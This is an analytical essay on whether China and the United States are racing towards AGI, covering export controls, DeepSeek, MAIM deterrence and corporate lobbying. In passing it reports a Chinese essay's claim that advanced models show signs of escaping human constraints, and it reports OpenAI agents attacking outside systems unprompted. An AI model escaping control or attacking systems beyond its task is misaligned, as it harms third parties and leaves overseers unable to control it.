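In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security and the most senior Chinese official to write about AI risk, listed six dangers. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that the first was the threat to China's political system and ideology, and that Chen named two American models as signs of a leap in hacking ability. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, notes that Chen did not mention human extinction and that Beijing had just dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering".

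Two months later *Qiushi* printed a warning much like the American ones. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, Qing (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival, Qing wrote. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal's website carried the passage again on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

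Qing's term 智能爆发 can be translated as "intelligence explosion", but some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Qing's sentence about AI acquiring its own goals fits the stronger meaning. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may treat the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that it does not call for a slowdown. Qing wanted AI to remain under human control but also wanted industry to have room to experiment. He condemned repeated rounds of export controls and proposed starting cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

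American readers could use the essay to support opposite conclusions. A government must believe that an intelligence explosion is possible before it will race to start one, so the essay removes one reason for thinking that Beijing would never race. But Qing presented the explosion as a danger to everyone and never as a prize. A Chinese government focused on spreading AI would publish this if it had begun to worry, and one that was racing might publish it to get its rival to slow down. Only six months earlier, the same journal had published an essay that used the language of competition. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, on the frontier and competitive landscape of AI, Yu (2026) relayed Xi's view that developing AI faster was a strategic question for China.

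The evidence changed so quickly that several published judgements soon ran into something their authors could not have known:

| Date | Judgement | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh: little evidence of a state drive for AGI | The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes AGI |
| October 2025 | Johnson: AGI is central to state strategy | The plan gives AGI half a sentence, and companies publish their leading models |
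| February 2026 | Chan: policymakers do not seem focused on a race | The Five-Year Plan, a month later |
| October 2026 | Rendall and colleagues: China is not obviously racing to superintelligence | The *Qiushi* essay, in November |

### The case against a state race

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", some of whom believe it and some of whom profit from it. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* made a similar case in September 2025, contrasting China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

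If these writers are right, Beijing should be setting adoption targets, spreading its research money thinly and letting companies publish their models, and the public record shows it doing all three. An order to pool the country's chips or to stop releasing models would be strong evidence against their view.

American analysts know least about China's military work on AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged having no visibility into China's defence sector, where a programme could stay hidden as the Soviet biological weapons programme did. A secret project would have to compete with companies for scarce chips, so a very large one would be harder to hide, but published plans would not reveal it.

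Critics who accuse Americans of projecting their ambitions onto China can also project American assumptions. If they expect a race to involve a single giant project and leaders who talk constantly about AGI, they may see neither in China and conclude that there is no race. Qian warns that Western analysts are listening for language that Chinese researchers have no incentive to use.

### The case that AGI is state policy

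Johnson's best argument is that the Party wants both AGI and widespread use of AI, so people who ask which one China wants are posing a false choice. Widespread use brings growth and political support, while breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreign technology. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to seize the opportunity and win the advantage in AI. CSET also interprets scientific papers as showing that China is moving towards broadly capable AI as a matter of state policy, with scholars working under a mandate to gain a "first mover advantage".

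The March 2026 plan partly supports Johnson's argument, since AGI did enter national policy in a context that made its meaning clear. But if widespread use of AI and frontier research both count as signs of a drive for AGI, almost nothing China does could count as evidence against one. Analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq when they took the failure to find weapons as a sign that the weapons were well hidden. Johnson should identify evidence that would weaken the argument, such as a budget that stays small while official references to AGI increase.

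The scientific papers have a different weakness as evidence. Scientists who need funds have good reason to present their personal ambitions as national goals, so official language in a paper may reflect the scientist's aims more than the state's. Qian, for example, describes state-backed laboratories creatively interpreting the AI+ plan to justify research on AGI.

Hannas and Chang told Kuo that both countries are "talking the same endgame". They based this view on Chinese documents, although the quote alone sounds like mirror imaging. CSET's summary describes Chinese research into reasoning, emotion and motivation that differs from the usual American programme. Hannas and Chang have better grounds than most for their account of what Chinese scientists want, but it is uncertain whether the leadership will fund it.

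### The case that companies are ahead of the state

By late 2026 a position between these two had gained support. jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming but not that artificial superintelligence is. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". If this view is right, companies will probably announce ambitious goals and automate their own research while the government keeps asking about factories and jobs.

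That account fits the evidence up to early December 2026 better than either a state race or general indifference to AGI. It explains why company leaders and official plans sound different, and why the money and chips remain scattered. The claim that companies are not interested in superintelligence is weaker. Alibaba's head called it the ultimate goal in 2025, and Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese financial press, reports that the world's leading laboratories are turning towards it. The distinction between wanting AGI and wanting superintelligence may not matter much anyway, because a company that built AGI to automate its research might go on to build superintelligence without having planned to.

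Being "pilled" is a Silicon Valley measure of belief in AGI. An analyst who applies it to Chinese companies will sort them by how closely they resemble American ones, which works poorly for a company like MiniMax. Qian reports that MiniMax's Chinese peers think it has no ambition to build AGI, yet its chief executive talks about what AGI requires, and AI writes most of its new code.

Outsiders also cannot see how long the government will lag behind the companies. Ideas have already moved from scientists to the government. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive and act in the physical world. The following year's Five-Year Plan promoted robots and cooperating AI agents in the same sentence as AGI, a path scientists had been describing for at least a year. A reading of Beijing's intentions that was correct in 2025 may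 have been out of date by the spring of 2026.

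## How one side's precautions alarm the other

Chinese analysts have the same difficulty reading Washington, though they have more official actions to interpret. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China as a precaution. Each government has had new responses from the other to judge, and enough of the record is public to check each judgement.

### The chip controls of October 2022

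On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in computing was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". On 7 October the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, including some that foreign companies produce with American technology. The department's stated reason was that China used such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights.

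*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review article by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, a critic of US export controls, traces them to compute governance, the theory that governments can control AI by controlling the hardware it needs. The theory's supporters at first worried about misuse by anyone, including terrorists. Triolo writes that in 2021 and 2022 their attention moved to China, and officials combined the theory with a search for "choke point technologies" that China could not easily get elsewhere.

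China's foreign ministry responded within a day, accusing Washington of abusing export controls to suppress Chinese companies and preserve its technological hegemony. In March 2023 President Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing the all-round containment of China. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing reports a widespread Chinese belief that American talk of security hides an intent to contain China's development.

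Much of this reading was accurate, and the controls were a hostile act. Sullivan had said publicly that he wanted the widest possible lead, and the controls served that aim by holding China back. The Chinese reading went too far in treating the controls as an attempt to stop China's development as a whole. The rules did not restrict ordinary chips, and trade in goods between the two countries reached a record of about $690 billion that year. Commercial rivalry explains little of the decision, since the controls deprived American chipmakers of some of their best customers.

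The controls also show why precautions are hard to keep narrow. An advanced chip works as well in a hospital as in a weapons laboratory, so Washington could not keep it from the Chinese army without keeping it from Chinese companies too. A government would have written similar rules whether it cared only about weapons or wanted to cripple China's AI industry.

### Self-reliance and the American reading of it

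China was trying to reduce its dependence on foreign technology years before the controls, and it set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of heavy investment and little regulation, when Chinese leaders hoped that state direction of AI would help close the gap with the United States. That policy was already five years old when the controls began, so they cannot have caused it.

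US export controls changed which chips Chinese companies wanted. Chinese developers had preferred Nvidia's chips, which were better than domestic ones and ran familiar software. Once Washington could cut off the supply, they had a reason to buy from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei as a safeguard. In May 2024 the Chinese state added a third chip fund, worth about $47 billion. Either fear or ambition would have led a government to do this.

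American officials paid more attention to the ambition. In August 2023, while the American commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. Members of Congress called for tighter export controls, and the Commerce Department tightened them that October and again in December 2024. The officials were right that China's chip industry was advancing. But anyone who took its drive for self-reliance as proof of hostile aims overlooked that a peaceful country would also seek self-reliance if its main supplier cut it off. State A made the same mistake about the data centres.

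The United States soon behaved like such a country. China restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which Triolo describes as retaliation for the American controls, and electric-vehicle makers had to stop some production. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in an American rare-earth mining company, clearly as a precaution.

Triolo also argues that Washington misunderstood "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces. He writes that the companies building China's best models are civilian and have little or no connection with the military. This addresses only part of the American concern, because an army can use a civilian product whatever its makers intended, and Chinese military writers have discussed using DeepSeek's models.

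The social scientist Edemilson Paraná describes a "technological security dilemma" in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the state-run Beijing Review. American restrictions strengthen China's push for self-reliance, and Chinese advances then strengthen the American case for more restrictions, even if neither government wants uncontrolled escalation. The evidence up to the end of 2024 fits this description fairly well, though both governments also wanted the lead for its own sake.

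### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones while apparently using much less computing power. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling this AI's "Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a "wake-up call" (Brown, *China’s DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms*). In February the Chinese state news agency Xinhua celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead.

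Comparing R1 to Sputnik was misleading about intent. The Soviet government launched Sputnik on a military rocket that could carry a warhead. DeepSeek was a private company that grew out of a hedge fund, and it published R1's weights for anyone to use. A reporter who covered the company told the Columbia Journalism Review that one source had said Americans think China wants to unseat them, when young Chinese engineers had simply been inspired by OpenAI and other new technology. R1 was good evidence of Chinese engineers' abilities but weak evidence of Beijing's goals. It was mainly a product of commercial rivalry, but politicians in both countries described it as a national victory or defeat.

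Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared how officials and internet users in the two countries discussed the Nvidia H800, the chip on which DeepSeek trained its model:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Government or state media** | A chokepoint that leaks | A blockade that failed |
| **Internet users** | A reason to worry about Nvidia's share price | A sign that China still depends on Nvidia's software |

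Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the October 2022 export rules and could legally sell it in China until Washington tightened them a year later. A US House committee nevertheless accused Nvidia of designing chips "while skirting US export controls", and asked whether other restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua concluded that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that controls could hold back Chinese AI. Both went beyond the evidence, because a model trained on chips that the first rules allowed could not show that smugglers had beaten the controls or that stricter controls would fail.

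Liu and Widder think that talk of a race sustains itself, because officials use it to justify spending and restrictions, then cite both as proof of the race. American officials, for instance, responded to a model that needed less computing power by calling for faster construction of data centres. Comments on Reddit and its Chinese counterpart, Zhihu, show that engineers and investors could look at the same chip without seeing a contest between states, though these users do not represent their countries.

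In April 2025 Washington also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China to satisfy the later rules, but it allowed them again in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Two weeks later China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip. The regulator published no proof of the flaws, but Chinese officials had good reason to distrust a concession that Lutnick had described as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent.

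### What Chinese writers think Americans want

Chinese commentators usually say that the United States wants to keep its dominant position. Ding Gang, a senior editor at *People's Daily*, made this argument in the Global Times article *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* (2025). He compared the chip controls with CoCom, the committee through which Western countries kept advanced technology from communist states during the Cold War. He called China a "defensive power" and accused the United States of favouring pre-emptive strikes. He also thought American fears of Chinese military AI revealed what Americans planned to do with their own. Three weeks later, after Washington had added 80 companies to its export restriction list, Global Times published *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025).

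Others think money matters more. *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, summarises an essay that blames the "profit-driven impulses of capital" for the direction of AI. The essay cites as evidence OpenAI's lobbying of the American government in March 2025 to promote "democratic AI". In *China's AI Gambit*, Liu Shaoshan, a leading Chinese robotics researcher, argues that American control of internet standards gave the United States power over what the world reads and says, and recommends that China gain similar influence by exporting its AI models. An American reader could take that advice as proof that China seeks dominance, though Liu presents it as copying what America did.

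Xiao's account is more measured and easier to check. She writes that American policy treated AI first as a general-purpose technology, then as a field of national competition, and finally as a security priority. American documents support her. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, had written that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

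A Chinese analyst could still read too much into these texts. Congress did not have to follow the commission's advice, and Amodei does not speak for the government. Katzke and Futerman observed in December 2024 that the dominant view in American politics still favored keeping a general technological lead, which does not require a race to superintelligence. Ding and Xiao also describe the American aim as a lead over China, and neither mentions superintelligence. On this point they were more accurate than a reader who took the boldest American proposals for national policy.

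Chinese officials also often say that the United States is in irreversible decline. Feng (2026) quotes Wang Dong, a professor at Peking University, as saying that outsiders saw an economy that could look resilient on paper and a political system that appeared more fragile. The American scholar David Lampton told Feng that each country believes the other has adopted a security strategy hostile to its core interests. These perceptions mirror each other, and each country also expects the other to weaken. This expectation can make restraint easier, because time seems to be on one's side, but it can also make a rival's controls look like the desperate act of a declining power.

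Abbe concludes, largely from the 2016 survey experiment about the South China Sea and Hawaii, that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China. In many psychological studies, East Asians give more weight than Americans to the circumstances that explain someone's behaviour, so it is surprising that Chinese respondents made little allowance for Washington's circumstances. Abbe suggests that concern for China's status may lead its leaders to see events as threats.

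General opinion has not always followed the same pattern. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* cites a 2020 poll in which 39% of Chinese respondents viewed the United States favourably and 28% unfavourably. About 73% of Americans viewed China unfavourably that year. By April 2024, a Tsinghua University survey found that 81% of Chinese people viewed the American government unfavourably, while Abbe reports that 71% of Americans viewed China unfavourably in 2026. The polls asked different questions, so the ten-point gap between the two latest figures means little. They suggest that Chinese opinion became much worse while the controls were tightening, though the pandemic and disputes over Taiwan and trade would have worsened it anyway.

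### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Export controls slow a rival's AI programme, but a government that feared the programme enough might attack it. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attack because each could destroy the other in return.

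If one state tries to reach superintelligence alone, it may come to dominate its rivals, or it may lose control of the system and harm them as much as itself. Either way, the rivals are better off stopping it. They can do so easily, because the largest AI projects depend on data centres and power supplies that are hard to hide or defend. Sabotage might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and end with missiles. Since every state can foresee this, none makes the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and believed that it already described the position of the leading AI powers. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, applies the same reasoning to how the United States might respond if Beijing took the lead and came close to an AI that could improve itself.

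A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM a government attacks because it estimates that a rival's research is close to success. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. DeepSeek's R1 surprised Washington even though the company had published its earlier models openly. The Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a single event nor an observable one.

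A hypothetical example shows how a government's errors in judging its rival's progress could lead it to attack without need. Suppose the government checks on its rival 1,000 times, and the rival is close to superintelligence on 5% of those occasions. The government's spies recognise a real approach 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time. They would give 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 30% of alarms would be real. Suppose also that the government thinks losing the race would be ten times as bad as the consequences of an attack, and that an attack has an even chance of stopping the project. On those assumptions, it should attack whenever it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rival is close. Since each alarm implies a 30% chance, the government would attack every time, and about 70% of its attacks would hit a rival that was not close to superintelligence.

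Poor intelligence also weakens deterrence. With these spies, a rival faces an 80% chance of attack at each check if it races and a 10% chance if it holds back, so holding back makes it much safer. If the spies recognised a real approach only 50% of the time and gave false alarms 40% of the time, a rival would gain little by holding back.

### Would governments carry out the threat?

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, questioning whether MAIM would bring the stability its supporters expected. Mazarr repeated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that the threat is not credible, that intelligence about a rival's progress is too unreliable to act on, and that there is no clear threshold for when to strike. A nuclear-armed state might doubt that its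 rival would risk a war over a training run, and so might ignore the threat until the rival carried it out.

In September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, so states will be tempted to sabotage one another whether or not anyone recommends it. The practical task, in their view, is to make that temptation less dangerous. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM invents a new danger, but it does not give governments a way to tell when a rival has come too close to such an advantage.

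*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines when leaders would want to attack. It treats the pressure to do so as depending on a set of variables, many of which concern what leaders expect AGI to do. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a short RAND summary, notes that uncertainty may make the pressure to act especially strong, or may discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or near the danger is. The invented government above acted on a 30% chance, but a more cautious one would wait for better evidence.

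Leaders who doubt that superintelligence is possible have no reason to attack anyone over it. Discussing a later version of the RAND paper in *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) therefore asks whether experts should inform policymakers fully about powerful AI, given that belief in it may make war more likely. He notes that most people would immediately say yes, but that the case for doing so is not conclusive. The same concern applies to officials in Beijing. In 2025 Triolo thought that they knew of the American belief in a decisive advantage but had probably not thought through its implications. The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026, which warns of an intelligence explosion, suggests that some of them now have.

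Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that seems harmless. They also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 and might risk it again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

Katzke and Futerman wrote three months before the MAIM paper appeared and started from a similar premise, that the first state to build superintelligence could overcome every rival's defences. They expected this to lead to war rather than deterrence. A state could race without a serious risk of attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win. The first condition contradicts the reason for racing, and secrecy is unlikely because of the size of the data centres. A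 rival that thinks it can win will not attack, but the leader's victory is then far from certain. They therefore saw the danger of attack as a reason for states to agree not to race.

A government might attack a nuclear-armed rival's superintelligence project if it thought that a cyberattack or a few conventional missiles would not provoke a nuclear response and would be less dangerous than permanent inferiority. It would have to strike before the project succeeded, because a finished superintelligence could defeat the attack. A government that accepts this reasoning feels pressure to act early, when it has the least information. If AI gave military advantages only gradually, however, rivals could catch up and would have much less reason to attack.

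Taiwan is another target because its factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Triolo fears that Beijing might move against the island if it believed American companies were using those chips to approach AGI. The export controls may raise this risk, since China would lose less from a war that stopped production of Taiwan's best chips if it already could not buy them.

Plans for such a crisis can cause alarm. In a CNAS report, Jacob Stokes recommends that Washington hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. He also raises the possibility of preventive strikes on Chinese data centres. A Chinese analyst could reasonably take these proposals as evidence that influential Americans are considering an attack, although a think tank does not decide policy and Stokes also recommends more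 diplomacy with China.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favours a defensive precaution in which the United States makes its AI industry resilient enough to keep working after an attack. A rival would then gain less by striking first, just as submarines that can survive a nuclear attack make such an attack less tempting. But mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) depends on each state's ability to stop the other's project. A government that relied on that ability would see a rival's hardened data centres as preparation for a race it could no longer prevent.

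## Who gains from an alarming estimate

Before a government restricts a rival's access to chips or hardens its own data centres, analysts' estimates of the rival have to reach the people who decide. Advisers argue over those estimates along the way, as do companies, agencies and experts who would gain from one decision or another. They can turn a cautious estimate into an alarming one without adding any new facts.

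### What committees do to an estimate

Governments usually judge their adversaries in committees, but three experiments by Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues suggest that groups do little to correct their members' biases. The experiments tested three biases that push decisions towards conflict: thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it, assuming that an adversary meant to do harm, and taking bigger gambles to avoid a loss. Neither groups with a hierarchy nor groups of equals significantly reduced these biases, and diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups "as a panacea for improving decision-making".

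In the later experiment by Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, groups also started with a higher estimate of an adversary's determination to stand firm and revised it less. The researchers concluded that first impressions may outweigh even a costly signal.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. An official puts the chance that a rival is a racer at 55%, and a committee puts it at 65%. The rival then does something that a restrainer is twice as likely to do as a racer. The official's estimate falls to 38%, and the official holds back. If the committee gave the evidence full weight, its estimate would fall to 48% and it would also hold back. If it treats the act as only 1.4 times as likely to come from a restrainer, its estimate falls only to 57% and it races. The experiment supports this example only by analogy, because it concerned resolve rather than hostility,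 and a frightened state may be as determined as an aggressive one.

The outcome also depends on which advisers take part. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) collected 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and used machine learning to estimate how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views. But presidents may also invite more hawks when a situation already looks dangerous, which would produce some of this pattern.

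Haste may also matter, because a committee that believes a race is nearly over has little time for careful thought. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer report four studies, including an experiment that put people under time pressure and an analysis of what Cold War officials wrote. Quick, intuitive thinking favoured retaliation and the deterrence model, while careful thought favoured diplomacy.

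### The Commission's Manhattan Project

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, contains the most prominent American proposal for a race. Its first recommendation is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a Pentagon rating that would give the project national priority for supplies.

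The Commission's findings about China are more cautious than its recommendation. It found that China was advancing rapidly and investing in military uses of AI such as unmanned vehicles and decision-making. But it judged that China was having "mixed success", and that the United States led in AI models, total computing power and, with its partners, advanced chips. None of the key findings lists AGI as a Chinese goal. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, said publicly that China was racing towards AGI, but the findings contain no evidence for this.

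Some of the Commission's evidence suggests that China is acting out of fear. The Commission recorded that in March 2023 China's government cited foreign "containment" to justify faster work on self-reliance. It also traced Chinese technology policy to a fear of domination by more advanced powers, the same fear that had helped motivate China's atomic bomb of 1964. A government with that history would probably answer an openly declared American race with one of its own.

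Two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the proposal with Axios (2025). Kuiken said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that it was critical for the United States to move first. This argument can be made without evidence about what Beijing is doing now. If the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, waiting for proof of a Chinese project is dangerous, as General Groves thought it was with Germany. The argument then depends on how large and lasting the advantage would be, which the Commission asserted more than it showed. The Commission's definition of AGI also left unclear what a country would have to build to be first, because it covered both systems "as good as" people and systems that surpass the best human minds at every task.

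### Companies and the race account

Helberg was also an adviser to the head of Palantir, a company that sells AI to armed forces. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, have studied how companies of this kind spread the belief in a race with China. An article by one of the four, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, sets out much of the study. It dates American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China published its AI plan, and describes what companies asked for when they raised the alarm:

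| Year | Who | Warning | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | China has launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | American companies will fall behind Chinese ones | Freedom to develop tools such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | California's AI safety bill will let China take the lead | Defeat of the bill |
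| 2025 | OpenAI | Authoritarian Chinese AI may prevail | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |

Altman made the 2017 claim to American intelligence officials, one of whom later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 submission to the government and brought it into every proposal. Defence contractors did well in these years. Scale AI won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, and its head, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

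Competing companies used similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) compares what they told the Trump administration as it prepared its AI plan. OpenAI warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", Anthropic cited China's work on powerful dual-use systems, and Google described a global competition that policy would decide.

It is harder to establish whether the companies persuaded anyone. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzed Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that industry witnesses linked lightly regulated AI to American values and to rivalry between countries. Several senators then took up the link to American values. But the witnesses may have chosen arguments they knew senators already liked. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything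 and you can get it done". If that is right, the companies were partly exploiting a fear that already existed.

The companies also argued for opposite policies in response to the same rivalry. According to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the best chips should stay under export controls but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology abroad. Nvidia called the controls misguided. Each position suited the company's business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and the chipmakers would like to sell to them.

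An alarm is less informative when its source has a motive for raising it, though it may still be true. Suppose an official sees a 30% chance that China is racing, and a company that profits from this belief would warn of a race with probability 0.95 if there were one and 0.9 if there were not. The company's warning should raise the official's estimate only to 31%. A chipmaker that sells to China would lose customers by giving such a warning. If it would do so with probability 0.4 if there were a race and 0.1 if there were not, its warning should raise the estimate from 30% to 63%.

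The same skepticism applies to people who offer reassurance. Researchers who work on cooperation with China have an incentive to believe that cooperation is possible, and chipmakers gain when US officials worry less. *Transformer* discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also funded RAND and CSET, two organisations the article lists among the influences on President Biden's China policy. The article therefore criticised people its own funder had supported, which makes its account of them somewhat more credible.

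### Officials' own reasons

Lobbying is a poor explanation for some American policies, including the export controls of October 2022, which made American chipmakers lose customers. *Transformer*, relying on reporting by *WIRED*, traces the controls to a few officials with backgrounds in research and policy. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. These officials shared some ideas with AI companies, such as the belief that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, but their concern about China came at least partly from their own work.

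Officials were also more emphatic about China in private than in public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who spoke to senior members of the Biden administration. In public these officials discussed ethics, misinformation and jobs, but in private, the reporters wrote, every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us". Officials who only wanted to please voters or donors would have had more reason to talk that way in public. This suggests that the Biden officials were sincere, but they could still have been misled.

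Some reasons to worry about Chinese AI hold whether or not China wants AGI. A rival army can use better drones, cyber weapons and intelligence analysis long before anyone builds a superintelligence. According to the American Enterprise Institute's account of a hearing, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued that AI was already changing how countries fight wars. He also cited a $2.5 billion chip-smuggling case, which shows strong Chinese demand for the chips but not how the buyers intend to use them.

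In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that Washington's concerns are genuine and that the competition is real. He objects to the strategy built on them, which assumes that the race has a single finish line, that the winner's prize is permanent, and that the only rational choice is to go as fast as possible while denying chips to China. A government can believe that a Chinese lead would be dangerous without making any of these assumptions.

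### Amodei's essay and its critics

People who argue that a Chinese lead would be dangerous may also ask for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing the improvement of AI models because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because, that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

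Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that, in Amodei's essay, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei thought these projects would run the loss-of-control risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, he thought, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them.

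This rule gives people a reason to distort estimates of the lead. If American companies are nine months ahead, they can slow by nine months, but if they are two months ahead, they can barely slow at all. People who want a slowdown therefore gain from a long estimate, while people who want to build faster gain from a short one. In May 2026 Anthropic described the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial and urged them not to squander it. Chip controls would lengthen the lead and so allow more caution. But Bauschard points out that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act.

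Amodei's interests are mixed. Chip restrictions would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, but slower frontier development and resident evaluators would also constrain Anthropic, and a company could ask for chip controls without proposing either. A general slowdown would probably hurt a leading company less than one trying to catch up.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He objects that Amodei never explains what a lead consists of or how a better model would produce military domination, which also takes factories, energy, minerals and trained soldiers. He notes that, by available counts, the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that advanced AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey the state that built it. This contradiction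 is only partial, because Amodei lists loss of control in a Chinese project as a separate danger, and it is a less serious problem than his failure to explain how a better model leads to domination.

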